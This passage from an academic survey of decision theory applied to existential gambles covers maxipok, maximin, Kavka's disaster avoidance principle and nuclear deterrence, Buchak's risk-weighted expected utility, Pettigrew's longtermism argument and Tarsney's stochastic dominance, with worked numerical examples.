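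Thorstad's argument therefore weakens the case for extreme caution without removing it. Someone who wants to delay a gamble because extinction risk is already high needs a reason to think the risk will later fall. If the reason is that advanced AI would protect humanity from all other extinction risks, delaying AI would also prolong humanity's exposure to those risks.

### Growing out of danger

The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell offer a different reason to expect the risk to fall. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins summarise their view: continued growth will probably produce a richer world that can devote more resources to safety. This fits Jones's finding that a year of life becomes worth more, relative to a year's consumption, as people get richer.

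Faster growth might then reduce the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a risk of 0.2% a year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 18%. If growth is twice as fast and the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. A technology that doubled the rate of growth would therefore make humanity safer as long as its transition risk was below about 9.5%.

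The calculation works for hazards that build up year by year, such as the chance of an accidental nuclear war. Other dangers may arise once with each new invention. Faster growth would bring the same inventions sooner and leave less time to prepare for them, so it could increase the total risk. Greater wealth also doesn't guarantee more safety, since governments and companies could spend the extra money on something else.

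### Futures between ruin and utopia

Maxipok treats every future without an existential catastrophe as about equally good. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) disputes this, and *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) sets out the case at length. Suppose terrorists could use bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce this century's extinction risk from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently entrench authoritarian control, making the whole future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government. But if humanity's survival without that government is worth 1, the future's expected value is 0.95 with the government and 0.99 without it.

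*Beyond Existential Risk* divides the effect of any action into two parts:

change in value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript 0 marks the status quo and 1 marks the action. For the world government, the first part is 0.01 and the second part is −0.05. Under maxipok, only the first part counts, which is reasonable if nothing people do now could make much difference to K.

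Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible one. The paper replies that an immortal dictator might never discover what is good, or might know and not care. Another defence of maxipok is that value has a ceiling, so most surviving civilisations end up close to it. The ceiling would have to be low enough for most futures to approach it, but high enough that the world is not already close to it.

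One could also argue that the best uses of resources are so much better than the rest that a future without them would be almost worthless by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on this, but adds that different groups might control different parts of space. If half of them used their resources in the best way, the future would have about half its possible value.

Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of anything short of extinction eventually fade. Dictatorships fall and values change, so a 5% loss would not last. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of itself and checking them for changes. Settlers might also hold distant star systems forever, if such systems are easier to defend than to attack. Both mechanisms are speculative, but so is the billion-year future the original argument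 relies on.

If surviving futures are not all about equally good, the size of a gamble's benefit matters again. If success would make the whole future 5% better than waiting could, the break-even risk is 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. But acting early could also make the future worse, since people would have less time to decide which values and institutions to make permanent. If haste would make the future 5% worse, waiting would be better even if it added nearly five percentage points of risk. Longer lives for the present generation would still be a tiny part of a very long future, because those lives end.

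Maxipok also assumes that survival is good on average. According to the paper, this assumption is a problem for anyone who defends the rule by putting a ceiling on goodness but no floor on badness. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If a wonderful society in one of them would already be close to the ceiling, a future that filled all of them with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of such a future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and maximising the chance of survival would be a mistake.

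## Precautionary rules for choosing between disasters

To follow maxipok, people have to know which option carries the lower total chance of catastrophe, but when a danger is new, they may have no estimate they can trust. Some philosophers have therefore looked for precautionary rules, which guard against the worst outcomes and need little or no information about probabilities.

### Maximin and its conditions

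Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose people can keep the world as it is, or take a gamble that leads either to a very good future or to extinction. Extinction is worse than the world as it is, so under maximin they should refuse the gamble, whatever the odds and however good the future might be.

Nobody could live by this rule all the time. A man with a painful illness who followed it would never cross the road to collect the cure, because a bus might kill him, while staying home would only mean more pain.

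John Rawls, who used maximin to defend his principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it reasonable only under three conditions: the chooser has good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the alternatives. The man with the illness should cross the road because he cares a great deal about the cure and knows that buses rarely hit people.

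In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to make the precautionary principle more exact. The principle is usually just that people should guard against serious harm before science has proved that it will occur. Gardiner proposed following maximin when all three conditions hold and the threats are realistic. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, all scholars who work on the principle seem to agree that far-fetched threats do not count, but they agree on little else. *There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim that his rule captures people's intuitions about the central cases. It uses the varied precautions taken in navigation to argue that no single rule could.

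For an existential gamble, the most contested condition is that the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Someone with a full-cup view, who thinks that life after seventy adds little, may meet this condition, but Bostrom does not. The condition also implies that the guaranteed minimum must be tolerable, since anyone who found it dreadful would care very much about doing better.

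Maximin gives even less help when refusal could also end in extinction, because both options then have the same worst outcome. A gamble with a 99% risk of extinction ties with a refusal that has a one-in-a-million risk. One way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes, which favours the gamble because its only other outcome is a splendid future, while the refusal's is the world as it is. Rawls's conditions exclude this case, since refusal no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum. Maximin therefore supports refusing an existential gamble only if people have a safe and tolerable alternative.

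Restoring the guarantee by dismissing the dangers of refusal as too remote to count requires a threshold, which must also apply to the gamble. Judging by the fossil evidence, three years of natural hazards could carry about as much risk of extinction as some accounts gave for the first nuclear test, so anyone who ignores one risk must also ignore the other. Sorting threats into realistic and far-fetched also requires some knowledge of their probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

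*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two motives for focusing on the worst case. People may lack precise probabilities and prefer to decide as if the odds were unfavourable, which is the motive behind Rawls's first condition. Or they may give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds, as in risk-weighted versions of expected utility.

### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

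In 1980, the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a choice in which no option is safe. A superpower in the Cold War could keep its nuclear weapons to deter its rival, or give them up. Keeping them carried a smaller chance of the graver disaster, nuclear war, while giving them up carried a larger chance of a lesser disaster, domination by the rival. Kavka argued that neither expected utility nor maximin could plausibly settle which policy a utilitarian should prefer.

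Calculating expected utility requires numbers, but Kavka's superpower has no reliable figures for how bad the disasters are or how likely they are. It is still confident that war is worse than domination, and that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament. Kavka calls this situation two-dimensional uncertainty. Seager (1984), in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?*, notes that Kavka uses these rough comparisons while denying that anyone reliably knows the actual probability of war.

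Maximin ignores even rough comparisons of how likely each disaster is. It would favour disarmament however unlikely war was, and even if domination were almost certain. Rawls's condition that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum also fails here, because that minimum is itself a disaster, and people would care a great deal about escaping it.

Kavka's alternative is the disaster avoidance principle, which *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (McMahan, 1986) quotes and criticises. Under this principle, when someone must choose between potential disasters under two-dimensional uncertainty, it is rational to pick the option under which any disaster is least likely. Kavka thought deterrence was that option because it gave the better chance of avoiding both war and domination, and he concluded that practising it was permissible from a utilitarian point of view. He conceded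 that the principle is no longer compelling if war under deterrence is likely, because there is then little hope of avoiding disaster and limiting its severity matters more.

The invented figures below show how the three rules differ. In this example, war is impossible after disarmament, domination is impossible under deterrence, and the loss from domination is set at 1.

| | Deterrence | Disarmament | Better option |
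|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear war | 2% | 0% | |
| Chance of domination | 0% | 10% | |
| Worst possible outcome (maximin) | War | Domination | Disarmament |
| Total chance of disaster (Kavka) | 2% | 10% | Deterrence |
| Expected loss if war is 3 times as bad as domination | 0.06 | 0.10 | Deterrence |
| Expected loss if war is 20 times as bad as domination | 0.40 | 0.10 | Disarmament |

Under expected utility, deterrence is better as long as

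(badness of war)/(badness of domination) < (chance of domination)/(chance of war)

The right-hand side is 10%/2%, or 5, so disarmament is better if war is more than five times as bad as domination. Kavka's principle ranks the options as expected utility would if the two disasters were equally bad. A superpower that follows the principle loses little when the disasters are about equally bad, but it could make a terrible mistake when one is thousands of times worse than the other.

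Maximin is the most sensitive of the three to small changes in probability. If disarmament still left a 0.1% chance of war, both options would have the same worst outcome and maximin would no longer favour disarmament, although the other figures would hardly change. In *The Ethics of the Bomb*, Sinnott-Armstrong (1990) objects more generally that people who look only at best and worst cases overlook how likely each one is. He thinks a good principle would use whatever information people have, and that every principle philosophers have suggested is controversial.

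Kavka's principle also depends on what counts as a disaster. If only existential catastrophes count, it amounts to maxipok. If the death of everyone now alive counts, even from old age over many decades, then never building superintelligence is certain to lead to disaster, and even a launch with a 99% risk of extinction would have a lower chance of disaster.

### Whether deterrence was the safer option

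Kavka's paper drew a comment from Bernard (1982), *Deterrence, utility, and rational choice*, in the same journal, and several philosophers later attacked the case for deterrence. McMahan's objection is that a ranking of the probabilities does not show which policy is more likely to avoid disaster, because each policy could lead to either disaster. Deterrence has the lower total risk if

w₁ + d₁ < w₂ + d₂

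where w and d are the chances of war and domination, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for deterrence and disarmament. Kavka assumes that w₁ is smaller than d₂. To reach his conclusion from rankings alone, he also has to assume that d₁ is no greater than w₂, meaning that domination under deterrence is no more likely than war after disarmament.

McMahan doubts that. A disarmed country would be unlikely to end up in a full-scale nuclear war, but supporters of deterrence often warned that even small gaps in American defences could let the Soviet Union coerce the United States into surrender. Suppose deterrence carries a 10% chance of war and a 5% chance of domination, and disarmament carries a 1% chance of war. If the chance of domination after disarmament is 12%, disarmament has the lower total risk, 13% against 15%. If it is 25%, deterrence has the lower total risk, 15% against 26%. The four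 probabilities rank in the same order in both cases, so knowing only their order is not enough to choose between the policies.

McMahan prefers a different principle, under which one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even though it makes a much less bad outcome more likely, provided that the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and other harmful effects do not outweigh the benefit. In the table above, disarmament removes a 2% chance of war but adds a 10% chance of domination, so his principle would not support it. The principle supports disarmament only if war under deterrence is fairly likely, and McMahan gives several reasons to think it is. Accurate missiles tempt each side to strike before its own missiles are destroyed, false alarms are frequent, and a country that relies on nuclear weapons encourages others to get them. Threatening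 a rival with annihilation also sustains the fear and hatred that lead to war.

The engineer Martin Hellman has since estimated that the risk of deterrence failing is on the order of 1% a year. At a steady 1%, the chance of a failure over the 30 years that McMahan had in mind would be about 26%. The absence of a nuclear war in that period is only weak evidence against Hellman's estimate, since it implies a 74% chance of no failure. Weiner (2023) describes a common reading of the Cold War's near misses, that level-headed people and technical safeguards tend to prevent disaster. The scholar Benoît Pelopidas has defended the alternative, that luck prevented a nuclear war.

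Others agreed that a utilitarian should calculate but disputed the calculation. In *Immoral Risks*, Douglas Lackey recalls concluding that deterrence passes a utilitarian test only if a one-sided attack after disarmament is more than fifteen times as likely as a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence. He did not believe that it was, so he thought utilitarianism condemned deterrence. Lackey compares war under deterrence with a nuclear attack on a disarmed country, whereas Kavka compares it with domination. McMahan thinks a rival would have little reason to launch a nuclear attack on a disarmed country except as blackmail.

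Counting future generations could change the result. McMahan argues that ensuring they exist matters much more than ensuring their freedom from Soviet domination. Suppose humanity would otherwise have a million good years, and a nuclear war would have a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. The expected loss from extinction alone would be 1,000 good years. A century of domination would take away at most 100, even if it made life worthless while it lasted. War would then be at least ten times as bad as domination, which is enough to favour disarmament given the probabilities in the table.

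That assumes domination would end. If it had a 1% chance of becoming permanent, and would then halve the value of every later year, the expected loss would be about 5,000 good years. Domination would then be the worse disaster as well as the more likely one, and deterrence would clearly be the better choice. McMahan gives reasons why the Soviet Union would struggle to control a large and hostile United States, and the Soviet state dissolved only five years after he published. But it might have lasted longer without rivals.

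McMahan also rejects the argument that a whole nation should be willing to risk destruction because many people would risk death to defend their country. Each person may accept the danger only because others would live on if they died, so their willingness to risk their own lives doesn't show that they would risk everyone's.

He concludes only that disarmament would be better than the deterrence practised in the 1980s. A smaller arsenal, just large enough to deter a nuclear attack, might be better than either. It would make extinction less likely if war came, might deter an attack equally well, and would let the United States see how the Soviet Union responded before giving up anything more.

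### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Even if deterrence gives the best chance of avoiding disaster, it may involve an immoral threat. If an enemy had already destroyed a country, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might threaten the rest of humanity. Most people think it is wrong to intend to do something wrong.

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka argues that deterrent threats are an exception to the principle that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. People who threaten retaliation to prevent an attack need not want to retaliate, and if the threat succeeds, they never have to carry it out. He concludes that it can be right to intend to retaliate even if retaliating would be wrong. Paradoxically, he adds, a fully rational and moral person could not form this intention, because they would know they had conclusive reasons not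 to retaliate. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that anyone who rejects the principle must explain why it is wrong to intend a murder that one never commits.

Kavka assumes that utilitarian considerations override others when the stakes are extremely high, even if nobody can calculate reliable expected utilities. He limits this assumption to cases where the stakes are harms rather than benefits, failing to act would probably expose people to serious injustice, and acting carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Nuclear deterrence might meet these conditions. A bet that could create a second Earth would not, since its aim is a benefit. Launching a dangerous AI to prevent death from old age would aim to prevent harm, but old age is not an injustice that one person inflicts on another.

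### When to stop investigating

Kavka's superpower has to choose with the information it has, but people considering a new technology can often study it first. They then have to decide when they have studied it enough. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) uses the term "knowledge gap" for missing information that bears on a decision. The downsides of precaution include the resources needed to narrow the gap, any risks the research creates, and the benefits people go without in the meantime.

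Regulators who license drugs fix a standard of evidence in advance. The standard may be somewhat arbitrary, but at some point making a decision matters more than gaining further certainty. Munthe argues that this reasoning fails when the possible harm is human extinction, because any sacrifice to prevent it then seems justified, and guarding against even one such danger could use up all of society's resources.

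Munthe compares the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to practise a religion. Haggstrom had replied to this comparison in a 2016 book that the evidence for existential risks is better than the evidence for hell. Munthe answers that any minimum standard of evidence needs its own justification. Ignoring enormous dangers because they are uncertain also seems to contradict the reason for worrying about them.

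The challenge is less severe if extinction is a finite loss. We usually learn more from the first study of a danger than from the hundredth, so someone trying to maximise humanity's chance of survival would spread their resources across many dangers. They would also protect the economy that pays for the research. But they might still spend far more than most people would accept, so they would still need to answer Munthe's question about where to stop.

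One of his suggestions is to look for an option that is good enough. He imagines ten policies for a new farming biotechnology, ranging from using it immediately to never using it, with increasing amounts of research in between. If the middle policy is good enough, stopping the research sooner would be irresponsible and continuing it longer would be hard to justify. People should then decide on the evidence they have.

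Munthe thinks the standard for "good enough" cannot just be a compromise between the available options. If everyone already lived for 300 years, almost no extra risk would be worth taking to reach 400 or 500. If the options were lives of 30, 40 or 50 years, perhaps none would be good enough. He does not say what the standard is. Bostrom and the supporters of the full-cup view would set very different standards, so applying Munthe's suggestion to existential gambles just restates their disagreement.

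Munthe is slightly more hopeful about a practical solution, which is to set end points before the research begins. People are reluctant to start vast projects with no clear plan, and to abandon them once they have started. A fixed end point helps with both problems, even if it is only reasonably well placed. But if the research ends without an answer, the end point does not tell people whether to use the technology or give it up.

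### When every option could be catastrophic

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson objected to rules that require people to prevent an activity merely because it might lead to catastrophe, since the preventive measures might lead to one too. A ban on advanced AI could leave humanity without a defence against an engineered virus, and an authority strong enough to enforce the ban could become a permanent tyranny. A rule against every option with some chance of catastrophe would then leave no permissible option, since even doing nothing carries some chance of it.

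This is a good objection to an absolute prohibition, but it does not apply to rules that compare options. Suppose the total chance of existential catastrophe is 10% if people launch a technology now, 8% if they wait 50 years and 12% if they ban it forever. An absolute prohibition rules out all three options, but people who minimise the chance of catastrophe would wait. This kind of precaution applies equally to the dangers of acting and of not acting.

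Excluding far-fetched threats answers the objection in easier cases. For example, a remote possibility that a vaccine programme could end civilisation is no reason to halt it during a deadly pandemic. But when every option carries a realistic danger, as in Kavka's example, excluding far-fetched threats does not help, and we have to compare the dangers.

People also have to compare whole plans. Suppose ten defences against pandemics each carry a 0.01% risk of causing a catastrophe. None would help much alone, but together they would remove a 1% risk. A cautious committee that reviewed them one at a time would reject all ten and leave the 1% risk in place, although accepting them all would have reduced the total risk to about 0.1%.

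Comparing the risks of two options doesn't always show which is safer. If the estimated ranges overlap, people may have to choose on other grounds, such as the size of the benefit or whether they could reverse the decision later.

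## Decision theories that allow aversion to risk

Precautionary rules are most useful when people have no probabilities they can trust. But someone who knows the odds exactly may still want to give more weight to the worse outcomes. Maximin counts only the worst outcome, while expected utility theory gives the worse outcomes no extra weight. In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defended risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that lies between the two.

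### Improvements over the worst outcome

Buchak's calculation starts from an option's worst possible outcome and adds the improvements that the option might bring. One can calculate ordinary expected utility in the same way, by multiplying each improvement by the chance of getting at least that much. Buchak first applies a function r to that chance. If the possible outcomes have utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, from worst to best, the option's score is

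REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

where P₂ is the chance of an outcome at least as good as the second-worst, P₃ the chance of one at least as good as the third-worst, and so on. The function r rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If r(p) = p, the score is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, possible improvements count for less, and the chooser is risk-averse.

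Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p². Suppose extinction is worth 0, a modest future 1 and a splendid future 2, and that all three are equally likely. The chance of at least a modest future is 2/3 and the chance of a splendid one is 1/3. Squaring these chances gives a score of 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, compared with an expected utility of 1. With this function, a gamble's score equals the expected utility of playing it twice and keeping the worse result.

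Risk weighting is different from valuing each additional unit of a good less. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys her two-hundredth new species as much as her first. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none, for an average of 50. It seems reasonable for her to choose the 49, even though she values each new species equally. If she weights probabilities by r(p) = p², the risky reserve scores only 25.

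Someone who thinks the millionth life saved matters as much as the first can reason the same way. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin as strong evidence that diminishing value cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion.

### How far the break-even risk falls

If extinction is worth 0, success B and a safe refusal A, a risk-averse person should gamble when r(1 − p) × B > A. With r(p) = p², this becomes

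p < 1 − √(A/B)

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. That means r(0.5) = 1/6, or roughly r(p) = p^2.6.

| Value of success, if a safe refusal is worth 1 | Expected utility | r(p) = p² | Near Buchak's limit | r(p) = p², if refusing carries a 10% chance of extinction |
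|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 5% | 4% | 14% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 24% | 36% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 42% | 55% |
| 35 | 97% | 83% | 75% | 85% |

Risk weighting roughly halves the acceptable risk when the gain is small. But if success is worth 35 times as much as refusal, as in Bostrom's model, even someone near Buchak's limit on reasonable risk aversion should accept a 75% chance of extinction. A person who finds that reckless has to object to the ratio of 35 or to the whole approach, because any further reasonable risk aversion would not lower the acceptable risk much.

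The break-even risks of 29% and 83% are also the ones that a curvature of 0.5 in life-years produced. A single choice between a gamble and a certainty therefore cannot reveal whether someone values later years less or weighs risks more heavily. Choices with more outcomes can. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described two such choices:

- $1 million for certain, or a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
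- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No assignment of utilities makes both answers maximise expected utility, because both choices offer a 10% chance of $5 million in exchange for an 11% chance of $1 million, and they differ only in the result in the other 89% of cases. Risk weighting allows both answers. For example, if nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p², then the certain million has a risk-weighted value of 1 and its alternative has 0.9901. In the second choice, the chance of $5 million has a value of 0.02 and the chance of $1 million has 0.0121.

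### When the safe option is itself uncertain

Unlike accepting a certain million, refusing a gamble usually carries some risk. If refusing carries a chance h of extinction, the break-even risk with r(p) = p² is 1 − (1 − h)√(A/B), as shown in the last column of the table. In the top row, where success is worth no more than a safe refusal, aversion to risk doesn't change the break-even risk.

The break-even risk also depends on how uncertain the quality of the future is. Suppose refusal is equally likely to lead to a future worth 0.5 or 1.5. Its expected utility is still 1, but its risk-weighted score is 0.75, so the break-even risk for a success worth 2 rises from 29% to 39%. If success is proportionally just as uncertain, with equal chances of being worth 1 or 3, the break-even risk returns to 29%. Aversion to risk therefore favours refusal only to the extent that refusal is the more predictable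 choice.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, use this point against Buchak's theory. A person who takes the certain million could still have a miserable life, and one who wins nothing could have a wonderful one. They therefore replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, with a standard deviation of a fifth of the value of $1 million. With r(p) = p², the "certain" million now scores 0.887 and the gamble 0.900, so the theory no longer supports the preference it was meant to justify. They consider even this spread implausibly small, and a larger one favors the gamble even more.

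The scores in Buchak's theory depend on how finely a person divides up the outcomes. In the example with three equally likely futures, someone who combined extinction and the modest future into one outcome, with a risk-weighted value of 1/4, would get a total of 4/9 instead of 5/9. Buchak therefore requires descriptions of outcomes to include everything the chooser cares about. This counts against the defence that people may decide for themselves how far ahead to look, and treat the million as the end of the matter. For an existential gamble, the descriptions must cover the whole range of futures that could follow a refusal, including those that are worse than extinction.

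### When extinction is not the worst outcome

Pettigrew applies risk weighting to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future for humanity and to make it a good one. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that makes extinction less likely, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity. Either donation changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures adjust in proportion. He measures value in years of extremely happy human life:

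| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years of happiness | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| A billion years of misery | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Under expected utility theory, a donation to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion years of happy life. With r(p) = p^1.5, the weight on the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable one rises to 1.5 in 10 million, almost five times as much. The Quiet End Foundation is then the best option and the Happy Future Fund the worst. This function is less cautious than p². Sheila would use it if she valued a 50% chance of 100 new species at about 35 for certain.

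Pettigrew does not recommend acting on this result. Many readers will take it as a reason to reject the longtermist's theory of value or the assumption that only consequences matter, and he takes no position on which conclusion to draw.

The result holds in his model whatever the probability of extinction. It may not hold if the happy future is better than the miserable one is bad. Great art and science, for example, might add value to a happy future, while their absence from a miserable one would subtract nothing. With r(p) = p^1.5, the result reverses if such goods make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable as it would be without them. It also depends on the probability of a billion years of misery, which nobody can estimate as precisely as the comparison requires. If that probability is below about 1 in 24 million, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice with p^1.5,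 and below about 1 in 100 million it is the better choice even with p².

The argument still exposes a mistake about existential gambles. Aversion to risk counts against gambling only if extinction is near the bottom of the possible outcomes. Suppose success is worth 2, an ordinary future 1, extinction 0 and lasting misery −4. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| Choices that carry a 10% chance of misery | Expected utility | r(p) = p² |
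|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 29% |
| Only refusing | 75% | 84% |
| Only gambling | 20% | no gamble is acceptable |
| Both | 45% | 26% |

If only refusing the gamble can lead to misery, a risk-averse person accepts a higher chance of extinction than a risk-neutral one. With an 11% chance of misery, the risk-averse person would prefer certain extinction to refusing. If only gambling can lead to misery, they will not gamble at all. People therefore have to judge which choice makes a terrible future more likely before they appeal to risk aversion. For example, a dangerous technology that could prevent a permanent tyranny might also create one.

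### Reducing misery without extinction

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply printed beside Pettigrew's paper in *The Monist*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) point out that a donor worried about a miserable future can do better by working directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever the donor's attitude to risk, turning a given chance of misery into a chance of a good future is better than turning it into a chance of extinction. In the example above, a refusal with a 10% chance of misery scores 0.05 with r(p) = p². Replacing the misery with extinction raises the score to 0.81, but replacing it with an ordinary future raises it to 1.

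They add that attempts to hasten extinction would probably make misery more likely. A voluntary end would need everyone's cooperation, and violent attempts could leave the survivors in a worse world. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do not claim that a late extinction would be better than an early one if those were the only choices. Their answer depends on there being a safer way to prevent misery. That is plausible but not certain, since threats of misery could return many times over a billion years.

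Pettigrew also argues that even a risk-neutral donor should act cautiously, because most of the people affected are risk-averse. He compares the donor to the leader of a roped group of eight climbers, who must decide whether to cross a dangerous section and cannot consult the others. Three of the climbers would want to turn back and five would go on, and he thinks the leader should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains this case better. That duty also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk.

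Future people raise another difficulty, because present choices affect who they will be. Suppose a couple's child would be cautious if born now, with an uncertain life, but adventurous if born later, with a secure one. Waiting is better given the cautious child's attitude to risk, and having a child now is better given the adventurous child's, so whichever the couple choose, they ought to have chosen the other. Mogensen objects that a person's risk-weighted welfare has no meaning if they might never exist. Pettigrew instead applies an average attitude to risk to everyone's total welfare, but this can treat two policies as equal even when every person affected prefers the same one. Mogensen doubts that this method respects anyone's attitude to risk.

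### Plans that people later abandon

Risk weighting violates the sure-thing principle, so a risk-averse person may abandon their plans, as in the asteroid example. Suppose there is an 89% chance that a dangerous technology proves impossible and humanity keeps a future worth 1. If the technology proves possible, humanity can either keep that future or use the technology, with a 10/11 chance of a future worth 2 and a 1/11 chance of extinction, worth 0. With r(p) = p², a plan to refuse the technology scores 1 and a plan to use it scores 0.9901, so the risk-averse person decides in advance to refuse. But once they learn that the technology is possible, using it scores 1.65 while refusing still scores 1, so they change their mind.

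The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1988 proof by the economist Peter Hammond that people who do not maximise expected utility must either be inconsistent over time in this way or let their choices depend on more than the consequences still open to them. For example, someone could keep the original plan because they remember the risk they faced when they made it. Defenders of other theories accept one of these drawbacks or deny that it is a sign of irrationality. The second drawback seems bearable, since countries commonly keep treaties they would not sign now, and doing so is often sensible.

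Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give an example that is harder to accept. Every civilisation has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia, worth 100, and otherwise becomes a dystopia, worth −100. With r(p) = p², a civilisation on one other planet scores −2, slightly worse than an empty planet, which scores 0. A 50% chance that someone will prevent that civilisation from arising ought to be an improvement for a person who thinks the planet would be better empty, but it lowers the score to −15.5. Adding the empty planet as a middle outcome cuts the weight on utopia from 0.49 to about 0.12, but the weight on dystopia only from 0.51 to about 0.28. Under a theory meant to encourage prudence, an extra chance to prevent a bad risk can therefore be a disadvantage.

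Risk aversion is also harder to defend when choices are repeated. With r(p) = p², a rescuer who can save 400 people for certain should refuse an 85% chance of saving 500, which scores about 361. But over a hundred such rescues, always gambling scores about 41,500, while always refusing scores only 40,000. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value across such a series, and that this gives them a reason to do so in each choice. The argument has little force for an existential gamble, because no series of other choices can average out its risk.

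### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney starts from a principle that both expected utility and Buchak's theory respect. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Tarsney proposes that a choice is rational as long as no other option dominates it.

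This seems far too permissive, since it allows someone to prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. It can be stricter for people who care about the total value in the world, because they are also unsure how much value the world contains apart from their choice. If that background amount could lie anywhere in a wide range, it is about as likely to fall just short of one total as another. The chance that an option lifts the world past a given total is then roughly proportional to the option's expected value. With enough uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value becomes dominant, provided that extreme background amounts are not too improbable.

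The effect can be worked out for a Laplace distribution, one of the curves Tarsney uses, in which extreme values become rarer at a constant rate. Success is worth 2, a safe refusal 1 and extinction 0. The figures are calculations from his principle and do not appear in the paper:

| Average error in estimating the background value | Gambling is required below a risk of | Refusing is required above a risk of |
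|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 49.75% | 50.25% |

These limits also apply to Buchak's risk-averse chooser, who never picks a dominated option. With the risk function r(p) = p², they would accept a risk of at most 29% if they considered the gamble alone. If they apply the same function to the total value of a world they know little about, they may have to accept a risk of 47.5%.

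Dominance is much harder to achieve when an option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. In Cowen's game, playing one round with a 51% chance of a second Earth is required once the average error is about 25 Earths. Committing to ten rounds for a 0.12% chance of 1,024 Earths is required only once the average error is about 2,500 Earths. People can therefore follow expected value in ordinary decisions without having to accept every long shot.

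Whether the principle requires someone to take an existential gamble depends on what else they think the universe contains. For a charitable donation, the background uncertainty is vast compared with the stakes. When the stakes are humanity's whole future, that uncertainty has to come mostly from things outside humanity, such as other civilisations. Someone confident that humanity is alone may have too little background uncertainty for either choice to dominate, and the principle then permits them to take or refuse the gamble. Tarsney concedes that it seems implausible at first for such background facts to affect what a person ought to do, but he defends the conclusion.

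## Whether a safer option is usually available

Most of the calculations so far compare taking a risk of extinction with refusing it. But people can often get part of the same benefit more safely. Some critics think this defeats the argument that rational agents would eventually exterminate life. In that argument, people accept a three-in-a-million chance of extinction about once a century until extinction happens.

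### The disagreement

The critics first called these wagers contrived, because people can almost always stake less than everything. Supporters of the argument agreed and said this was why they had assumed one such wager a century instead of billions a day. The critics then went further, arguing that low-risk wagers are almost always available whether or not high-risk ones are, and that anyone with a long time horizon should prefer them, even if that means giving up a great deal. They thought a serious risk of extinction was worth taking only if refusing it would make the future permanently and substantially worse. Avoiding a long and bloody war would not justify the risk, because humanity would recover from the war.

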